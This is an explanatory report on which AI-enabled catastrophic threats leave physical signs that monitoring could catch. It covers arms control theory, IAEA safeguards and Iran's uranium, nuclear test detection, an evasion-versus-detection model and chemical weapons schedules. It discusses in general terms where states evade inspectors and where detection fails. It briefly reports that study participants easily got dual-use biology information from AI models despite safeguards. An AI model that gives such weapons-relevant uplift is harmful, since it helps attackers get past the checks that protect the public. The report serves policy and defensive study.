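# Which AI-enabled catastrophic threats leave physical signs that monitoring could catch

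## What a physical signature is and how monitoring uses it

Governments have long tried to stop weapons of mass destruction by watching for the things people need to make them. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates that work, because software that helps with research and programming could also help a state, a criminal group or a single person cause a catastrophe. Governments worry about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass deception and attacks on the financial system. These threats differ greatly in what an outsider could notice. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes an industrial plant with special machines and a stock of uranium, while someone can find a dangerous flaw in a widely used program with an ordinary office computer.

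A *physical signature* is an observable trace that an activity leaves in the material world, such as a building, an emission, heat, or a delivery of unusual equipment. A *digital trace* is a record of an activity inside a computer system, such as an account log or a payment record. Outsiders can photograph a plant by satellite without permission, but they can read a company's logs only if the company or a court gives them access. Many activities leave both kinds of evidence, as when a firm buys a specialised pump and receives a crate and an invoice.

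When a sign appears matters as much as how visible it is. A state that wants a uranium bomb has to build and run an enrichment plant first, so the sign comes well before the harm. Patients who arrive at hospitals with the same rare illness are also a sign, but they arrive after someone has released the germ. Hospital reports can limit the outbreak and help to find the culprit, but they cannot prevent the attack.

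### Kinds of monitoring

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe monitoring, detection and verification as tools for finding "the signatures and observables of nuclear proliferation". Verification means checking whether a state or firm follows an agreed rule. States do some of this work together and some alone.

Inspection is the main cooperative method. A state declares its sites and materials, and inspectors visit, measure and compare what they find with the records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for civilian nuclear material under the name *safeguards*. The weakness of this method is that the state chooses what to declare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts how Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Outsiders learned of them only when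 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

States can monitor from a distance without permission, using satellites, aircraft and instruments that detect distant explosions or traces in the air. They add information from spies and intercepted messages. Diplomats call a state's own tools of this kind "national technical means". These tools are good at finding large objects but poor at detecting what is under a roof. In 1967, during negotiations on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a senior American official said that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility, but that without inspection nobody could usually tell what went on inside.

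Suppliers can monitor too, and they matter most at a *chokepoint*, a step that an activity can hardly avoid and that few suppliers or places control. An *export control* is a rule that certain goods, software or knowledge may leave a country only with a licence, which lets an official ask who the buyer is and what the goods are for. Nuclear exporters, for example, keep a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers IAEA oversight. Export controls now apply to AI as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how the United States uses them on advanced chips, and on the equipment that makes them, to limit China's access to computing power.

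Suppliers can also check orders whether or not the goods cross a border. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, recommends that firms screen orders for materials and custom-made substances. It also recommends restricting AI systems from buying or synthesising things on their own. Both measures place a check at the point where carrying out a plan requires ordering physical goods. They do little when the goods are ordinary, such as laptops, because nobody can usefully screen those sales.

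### Why states can control some technologies and not others

Nearly every technology is *dual use*, meaning it has both lawful civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why states accept inspectors in nuclear plants but have no treaty limiting cyber weapons. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed an explanation based on two properties that vary between technologies.

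*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four features: its physical appearance, whether military and civilian versions come from different production processes, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to identify as military because no cargo vessel carries heavy guns and armour. Military uses of biotechnology are hard to identify, partly because the dangerous agents are microscopic and many have peaceful uses.

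*Integration* is how widely the economy and the armed forces use a technology. It grows as the technology becomes cheaper and finds more uses. It matters for monitoring because inspecting a technology used in every base and factory also reveals a great deal that no treaty covers, whereas inspecting a niche technology reveals little beyond the technology itself. Low distinguishability means that a deal requires more inspection, and high integration makes that inspection riskier for the country being inspected.

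Put together, the two properties give four combinations.

| | Niche use | Use throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal. Long-range missiles since 1970; satellites before 1970 | Deals possible if inspections stay limited. Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals possible, usually with intrusive inspections. Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | The "dead zone". Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970, motor vehicles |

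Vaynman and Volpe tested the scheme on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, drawing on arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and histories of failed talks. Because several technologies changed category over time, there are 29 cases. Five fall in the dead zone, and only one of them produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

The most persuasive cases are those in which a weapon's visibility changed while the weapon stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open pads.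 American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides signed limits on ballistic missiles.

Peaceful and military space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did few things, and their purpose was clear from how they looked. But by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

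The rest of the data deserves more caution. Only two cases fall in the most favourable category. Among the six that are niche but hard to tell apart, three produced no agreement, and Vaynman and Volpe count two of those three as inconclusive. The scores are also their own judgements, though they published their scoring rules. The scheme is a good guide to where monitoring will struggle, but it is not precise enough to predict a particular treaty.

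### The price of letting inspectors in

Behind the scheme lies a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman had already worked out in a formal model. One state could arm in secret. The other watches it, and rewards it for holding back. Let τ be the chance that monitoring exposes an unfinished arming effort in a given period, λ the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and k its cost. S is what the deal saves the two sides compared with what happens once it breaks down, and G is what the cheat gains by being armed instead of caught and punished. Fear of exposure keeps the first state honest only if

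δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ, a number below 1, gives future gains a little less weight than present ones. The left side is the largest reward that the cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of exposure. (A finished weapon becomes known anyway in the model, which is why λ appears there.) The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

States need better monitoring to limit a weapon that offers a larger military advantage or that can be built faster. If satellites and spies can provide that monitoring, no state has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that the great powers between the world wars managed to limit the building of large warships, but not armies or air forces, because spies could reliably check on a rival's warships under construction.

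When intelligence is not enough to verify compliance, the first state has to admit inspectors. In the model, there is a limit to how much access it can safely give, because inspectors may learn so much about its defences that their own government would rather attack than keep the deal. If proving compliance takes more access than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

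Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the interwar and Cold War arms races, and estimate that the three cases together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. That figure counts all the arming in these cases, including any that the trade-off did not cause.

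The model helps explain why monitors concentrate on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear bomb. Making it takes large plants that are few, slow and hard to disguise. Building the material into a weapon is a smaller, quicker job, which a state could do at any of many military bases and pass off as a test of ordinary explosives. Monitoring the material can therefore give warning without requiring a state to reveal too many secrets, which is why so much of the dispute with Iran is about its uranium.

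### What the theory leaves out

Vaynman and Volpe ask how a technology helps or hinders a deal when everything else, including politics, is equal, which is seldom the case in practice. The technical problem of verification comes up only after both sides are open to a deal, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. Long-range missiles belong to the easiest category in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, but New START, the last binding agreement that let the United States and Russia check each other's strategic nuclear forces, still expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026).

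Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can also make an arms control agreement between enemies possible. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

A second gap, which matters more for AI, is that the theory covers only states and their weapons and deliberately leaves out components such as microprocessors. Scam gangs and lone attackers are not parties to treaties, so suppliers, police and the companies that hold the logs have to detect them. The two properties are still useful there, because a supplier who cannot tell a harmful order from a lawful one has the same problem as an inspector who cannot tell a weapon from a tool.

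Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI itself to fall in the dead zone because it will look like civilian AI from the outside and will be everywhere. They suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour instead of limits on possession, but admit that a violation shows only after the damage is done. The Federation of American Scientists likewise finds AI systems hard to observe and verify from outside. The large data centres that train the most capable models are a partial exception, because buildings full of chips leave physical signatures.

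### What AI can supply and what it cannot

AI can supply knowledge, designs, plans and any other work done at a keyboard, but it cannot by itself supply uranium, regulated chemicals, laboratory equipment or the weeks that an experiment takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction for biological and chemical weapons. It finds that AI can reduce the expertise needed, but reports that some experts think novices still have serious difficulty getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. It says it remains very uncertain how far the overall danger has risen.

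Two trials from 2026 show how much AI's effect on biology tasks done on a computer can differ from its effect on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Researchers use the term *uplift* for the ability that AI gives someone beyond what other sources would. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models, despite the safeguards.

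*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Only nine people completed them in all, too few to rule out a modest effect. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range that includes no effect.

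The laboratory result offers no lasting reassurance, because the models dated from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have followed. The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so it measured their skill at the bench but not how an attacker would get a laboratory. Better models may well close the gap in skill, but an attacker would still need a laboratory and supplies, which suppliers and inspectors can see. A cyberattack requires little or no equipment or supplies that they could see, because nearly all of the work happens at the keyboard.

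AI can also help monitors by sorting satellite images and other data faster than analysts can, which should make some signatures easier to find. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that better monitoring does not always make agreements easier to reach. A state may be reluctant to accept monitoring because it knows that an AI system that can pick out a banned missile in a photograph can also pick out everything else on the base.

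Five questions follow, and they apply to every route from uranium to market crashes:

1. What physical thing must exist before the harm can happen? If the honest answer is "a computer", most of the tools above have nothing to hold on to.
2. Can an observer tell that thing from lawful activity? A fermenter may be making vaccine, and a room full of phones may belong to a marketing firm.
3. Who may look? It may be an international inspector, a state with satellites, a supplier with an order form, or only the company that owns the server.
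4. Does the warning come in time for someone to act on it?
5. Which signs does AI remove, and which does it make easier to find? Software that stands in for a team of specialists removes the hiring, the travel and the talk that might have given the team away, but whoever uses it may still have to order the same equipment.

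## Nuclear weapons: Iran's uranium and the inspectors kept away from it

The core of a nuclear bomb is made of either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a state has to reprocess the spent fuel, which means separating out the plutonium in a heavily shielded chemical plant.

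Both routes need the large, slow plants that monitors look for. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) names detectable emissions as another sign. Infrared satellites can pick up heat from some of these sites, purchases of special equipment show up in trade records, and work with uranium leaves microscopic particles on nearby surfaces. Assembling the finished weapon is much harder to detect.

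Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes beyond basic research that have come to light since 1991. They are Iraq's enrichment effort from before the Gulf War, the Iranian enrichment and heavy-water sites revealed in 2002, a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, and the programme that North Korea restarted after a freeze from 1994 to 2002. All four involved making bomb material. The count leaves out any programme that nobody found, but it suggests that monitors are right to concentrate on the material.

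### How the agency keeps track of uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. Each state first declares its nuclear facilities, their design and how much nuclear material each one holds. Inspectors study the design and then visit the facility to check that it matches, because an extra pipe or an unexplained room could be used for undeclared activities.

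Accounting comes next, and it resembles a stocktake in a warehouse. For each facility, the agency works out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock

where the closing stock is what people actually measure at the end of the period. The answer is rarely exactly zero, since instruments are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the inside of equipment. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than those errors can explain. In a plant that handles tonnes of material, even a small percentage error can be a worrying quantity, so the agency does not depend on the arithmetic alone.

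The agency also uses seals and cameras. An inspector measures a container, closes it with a seal that shows any tampering, and leaves a camera running in the room. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*. If it is lost, inspectors have to find and measure the material again, and if some of it has moved, they may have to use the owner's records to reconstruct where it went.

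The agency uses two further methods to look for things the state has left out of its declaration. Inspectors wipe surfaces with small cloths, and laboratories examine the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles can show how highly uranium was enriched there, which the agency can compare with what the state declared. Analysts in Vienna study commercial satellite images for new buildings, digging or unusual traffic.

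The agency applies safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in more than 180 countries, and in recent years its staff have carried out about 3,000 field checks a year. They return more often when a state could turn the material into a bomb more quickly. For highly enriched uranium, which the agency defines as 20% uranium-235 or more, it aims to detect within one month if a bomb's worth goes missing, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

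### What changed after Iraq

Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared, so they almost entirely missed Iraq's large secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre they visited regularly. They checked the declared material correctly, but their mandate gave them little reason or power to look in the other buildings.

The remedy was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the agency's board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must describe much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit places beyond the declared facilities, usually with a day's notice, and take swipe samples there. This lets the agency draw conclusions about undeclared activity, whereas the older agreements mainly let it confirm that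 declared material was still in place.

The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the protocol and the ordinary safeguards agreement together as the current standard for verification. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied it provisionally for two periods and stopped in February 2021.

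Iraq's programme also relied on foreign suppliers, and the discovery led exporters to tighten their rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, for which India had used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's trigger list covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Members should export these to a state without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA safeguards all of that state's nuclear activities. After the discovery in Iraq, the group added a second list for dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools.

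The group's guidelines are not a treaty. Each government writes them into its own law, issues its own licences and decides how hard to enforce them. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a change. Its best-known failure is the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. Allison and Herzog say the exposure of that network pushed governments to combine trade, shipping and other data to find illicit buyers. Export controls are therefore best understood as a way to slow a programme and create evidence of it. A refused licence or an odd order can alert intelligence agencies even if the buyer finds another seller.

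### How the agency lost sight of Iran's stock

Iran had been in dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency for years before anyone bombed its nuclear sites. The dispute arose from uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites, according to ABC News in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 12 June 2025, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain undeclared material and activities.

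On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began its attack that morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were operating.

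The agency's last full account of the uranium therefore dates from just before the war. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, but 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's statements and the plants' past operating records.

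To compare stocks of different materials, the agency counts in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for the material it would lose in the process. For highly enriched uranium, the agency sets it at 25 kg of uranium-235. If the whole 440.9 kg was at 60%, the calculation is

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

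264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

That is where the common estimate of about ten bombs comes from. It is an upper figure, because "up to 60%" includes material slightly below 60%, and it counts the bombs that could be made from the uranium, not existing weapons. The accounting has to be precise, because a single significant quantity at 60% is about 42 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. An inspector who found 90% of the material would still be missing more than one significant quantity. The 8 kg that the agency estimated but did not verify is about a fifth of a significant quantity, too little to change the overall estimate much.

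Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025, and in September the agency and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume other inspections. In October and November, inspectors visited facilities at Bushehr three times and made seven visits to four undamaged facilities in Tehran. On 20 November, the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium stock, and Iran declared the same day that the Cairo agreement was no longer in effect. By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in an early stage of construction, but had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

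The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. An interim accord between Washington and Tehran in June raised hopes that they would resume. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether anything was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let inspectors in. Iran says the United States broke the accord three weeks after signing it and resumed its attacks.

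In September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association thinks the council is unlikely to act, because China and Russia voted against the report and can veto any action (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By November, Bushehr was the only Iranian site that inspectors had visited since the February attacks. It runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, the least worrying material in the country.

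### The plant nobody can place

The agency is increasingly concerned about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency told member states that it did not know the plant's exact location, whether the plant held nuclear material or what state it was in. Reuters reports in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Grossi said in March that the agency believed much of the uranium enriched to 60% was in those tunnels. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but inspectors have not been able to confirm this.

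In February 2021, Iran stopped following a rule on when states must report new nuclear facilities, which helps explain how the agency could know so little about a declared plant. The rule requires states with significant nuclear activities to send design information as soon as they decide to build a facility. An older version required it only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Without the newer rule, construction in Iran could be well advanced before inspectors heard about it. Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the newer rule, and the agency considers this a breach of Iran's legal obligations.

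The agency has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, so it cannot tell how many exist. The number matters because uranium enriched to 60% is close to weapons grade, and enriching it the rest of the way would need a working plant. Before the war, a secret attempt to do this would have had to start at sites that inspectors visited often. Now the agency cannot account for the uranium, the centrifuges or one of the buildings.

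Satellite images have replaced only a little of what inspectors could learn on site. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It also saw activity at the bombed enrichment sites, but said it could not tell what the activity was for without going inside. Vehicles at a tunnel entrance could be there to move uranium, clear rubble or block the entrance against another attack.

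### Who is responsible for the gap

Iran argues that the attackers caused the loss of knowledge and should bear the blame. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the board that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" while the war and the threats continued. He added that the agency had stopped inspections first and had never reported the diversion of even a gram of material in Iran. In November he repeated that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

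France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States answered the safety argument in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They accept that safety concerns affected the inspections but cite the agency as saying that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. They also say that a state can never suspend its safeguards duties. In November they complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about the uranium stock for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

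Iran is plainly right that the war ended the inspections, but safety is a weaker reason for withholding paperwork. The safeguards agreement requires a written report on the bombed facilities and the material in them. Iran has not sent one, although it could do so without admitting anyone to a dangerous site. The report would tell the agency where the uranium is, and Iran fears that its enemies would find out too. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that Iran had complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and had stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential.

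This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, in which the openness that would prove compliance also helps an enemy choose targets. Iran's complaint does not show that it is innocent, since a state hiding a weapons effort would say the same thing. The agency has not found that Iran diverted uranium to a weapon, but it can no longer rule this out.

### Listening for nuclear tests

A state that builds a bomb may want to test it, and the explosion would leave signs that can be detected in other countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. The nine include the United States, China and Iran. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, nevertheless runs a worldwide monitoring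 network, with more than 300 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories in place.

The network uses four kinds of sensor:

- Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground and do most of the work for underground tests.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound travelling through the oceans.
- Infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect radioactive gases.

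The first three can locate an explosion but cannot always show that it was nuclear. Detecting the right kind of radioactive gas can show this, but the gas may take days or weeks to leak out and drift to a station, and sometimes none escapes.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. Although the network was far from complete at the time, it recorded the explosion at magnitude 4.1, and a station in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon about two weeks later.

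The CTBTO's monitoring network is least reliable for small explosions. The CTBTO aims to detect a one-kiloton test at least 90% of the time, and says the network can now generally identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more. Smaller explosions begin to look like minor earthquakes or mine blasts, and some experiments release so little nuclear energy that no distant sensor could detect them.

A dispute in 2026 involved an alleged test in this range. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to weaken its seismic signal. China denied it and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time.

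Later that month, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan was very unlikely to be anything other than an explosion. The CTBTO confirmed that its station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. It said they were far below the level at which its network can recognise a test, and that it could not determine the cause from these data alone.

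A seismic signal that faint could have come from a very small test or from any of several harmless causes. The American accusation therefore has to rest on other intelligence, and the network's failure to identify a test does not prove that China did not conduct one. An inspection of the site might have resolved the question, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

### What AI changes

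AI can supply designs but not uranium, so it mostly helps with designing and building the weapon, the stage monitors already see least. A state starting from nothing would still have to produce the material, so AI changes the chance of detection only modestly. A state that already has material outside inspectors' view has fewer visible steps left, and with AI's help a smaller or less experienced team might be able to complete them.

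Allison and Herzog are more worried, arguing that general-purpose AI could make scarce nuclear expertise widely available and, together with advanced manufacturing and simulation software, reduce the need for conspicuous factories, foreign suppliers and tests. Companies improve these models because AI for science and programming is profitable, whatever the effect on nuclear weapons. Inspectors' tools improve more slowly, often after a crisis such as the discovery in Iraq.

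They express this race as a model. An index P stands for the ability to evade detection and an index D for the ability to detect. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detectors begin 30 points ahead. P follows an S-shaped curve

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is time in years and g is the speed of growth. The ceiling of 120 represents the limits that physics and the supply of material place on even the best designers. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

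0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

which means that it falls as evaders catch up but never goes below 10%. Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Adding up the attempts that escape detection gives an expected number R over ten years, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

The scenarios differ in how quickly P grows. In "Limited AI" it doubles about every three years at first, in "Disruptive AI" about every two years, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", in which governments improve detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and make it more accurate. In another variation, up to four times as many states try for a bomb once evaders are far ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

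| | Usual detector upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, more states try | Moonshot, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited AI** | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| **Disruptive AI** | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| **Transformative AI** | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores, the ceiling, the size of the upgrades and the rate of attempts because they seemed plausible. They present the model as a way to structure the problem, so these percentages are not forecasts. A score of 20 does not correspond to any measured ability to hide a programme. Allison and Herzog do offer some support for the rate of attempts. About ten states have the technical knowledge to make bomb material but no bomb, and a yearly chance of 0.5% for each gives 0.05 attempts a year. The historical record gives a similar rate for programmes that began in 1991 or later, but it includes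 only those that somebody discovered.

The assumptions matter even more than the table suggests, because the chance of detection falls sharply around the point where evaders overtake detectors. The formula gives a 98% chance of detection when detectors lead by 10 points, but only 12% when evaders lead by 10. R therefore depends almost entirely on when P overtakes D. With limited AI, that happens after about 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years of the decade. Multiplying 3.7 by the 0.05 attempts a year and the 90% that escape detection gives 0.17, the R that Allison and Herzog report. With transformative AI, P overtakes D after about 1.1 years, and the same shortcut gives their 0.40.

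The most encouraging result is similarly fragile. The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk under limited AI because it raises D to 82, and P reaches only 80 by the end of the tenth year. P passes 82 about four months later, so the same assumptions would have produced a substantial risk over a 15-year horizon.

The argument about timing remains useful. If evasion improves steadily while detection improves in occasional jumps, early investment in detection improves safety more than a larger investment later, and very rapid progress could make any upgrade too late. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest scenario governments would have to limit access to the technology itself, for example through controls on AI models, and reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. Such controls are difficult to enforce for models that anyone can download, because copying a file involves no shipment that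 customs officers could stop.

### Why more knowledge may not mean more bombs

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is less convinced that new technology will spread nuclear weapons. As Allison and Herzog describe his argument, states may struggle to integrate emerging technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complicated equipment, skills learned only through practice, and badly run institutions slowed earlier programmes even when the technology was available.

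Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is cheap, general and already widely used, so a state will probably have people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of military drone operations. AI may also teach some of the practical skills whose absence held back earlier programmes.

The comparison works better for design than for production. Ukrainian hobbyists could buy their motors and cameras from ordinary shops, but there is no consumer market for enrichment plants. AI can advise an engineer on why a machine keeps failing, which may shorten the delays Montgomery has in mind, but the organisation still has to obtain parts, run the plant reliably and keep hundreds of people working together. Allison and Herzog concede part of this when they cap P. How much AI reduces the practical obstacles is an empirical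 question, but the answer is an assumption in the model.

Inspectors are adopting AI as well. The IAEA is applying it to remote monitoring, where software can flag unusual moments in surveillance footage that a person would otherwise have to watch. It is also developing *digital twins*, computer models that show how a facility should behave. The CTBTO uses machine learning to help distinguish earthquakes from explosions, and intelligence agencies use it to find suspicious patterns in trade and financial records. Allison and Herzog warn that useful tools can go unused for years while agencies test them and member states argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. They propose a joint programme of governments, monitoring organisations and companies to bring new sensors and software into use faster.

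Such tools would help most when monitors have too much data to examine, but at Isfahan the agency has too little. Software could count the vehicles at the tunnel entrance every day and compare them with years of earlier images, but it could not show whether the containers inside still hold 440.9 kg of uranium. An inspector has to go in, check the seals and measure what is there to establish that.

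## Chemical weapons: Syria's undeclared programme

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, a rare material that comes from a few conspicuous plants, but chemical weapons have no equivalent. Factories all over the world use toxic chemicals to make plastics, medicines and pesticides. A plant that makes nerve agents, poisons that disrupt muscle control and can stop a person breathing, may look much like a pesticide plant. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place chemical weapons among the niche technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Arms control deals for these technologies usually require intrusive inspections.

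The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. When the United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, members had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Syria had also declared a stockpile, but it kept part of its programme out of the declaration.

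### What the treaty bans and what inspectors check

Under the treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Diplomats call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, because cities need it to treat drinking water, but it counts as a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, told Syria to declare any chlorine it held for prohibited purposes, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

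The criterion stops a government from escaping the ban by inventing a poison that nobody has listed. But inspectors cannot measure intentions, and a factory manager filling in a form needs to know which chemicals to put on it. Routine checks therefore rely on three lists, called *schedules*:

- Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use. States may keep only small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
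- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or ingredients and that industry uses on a modest scale.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. One is phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

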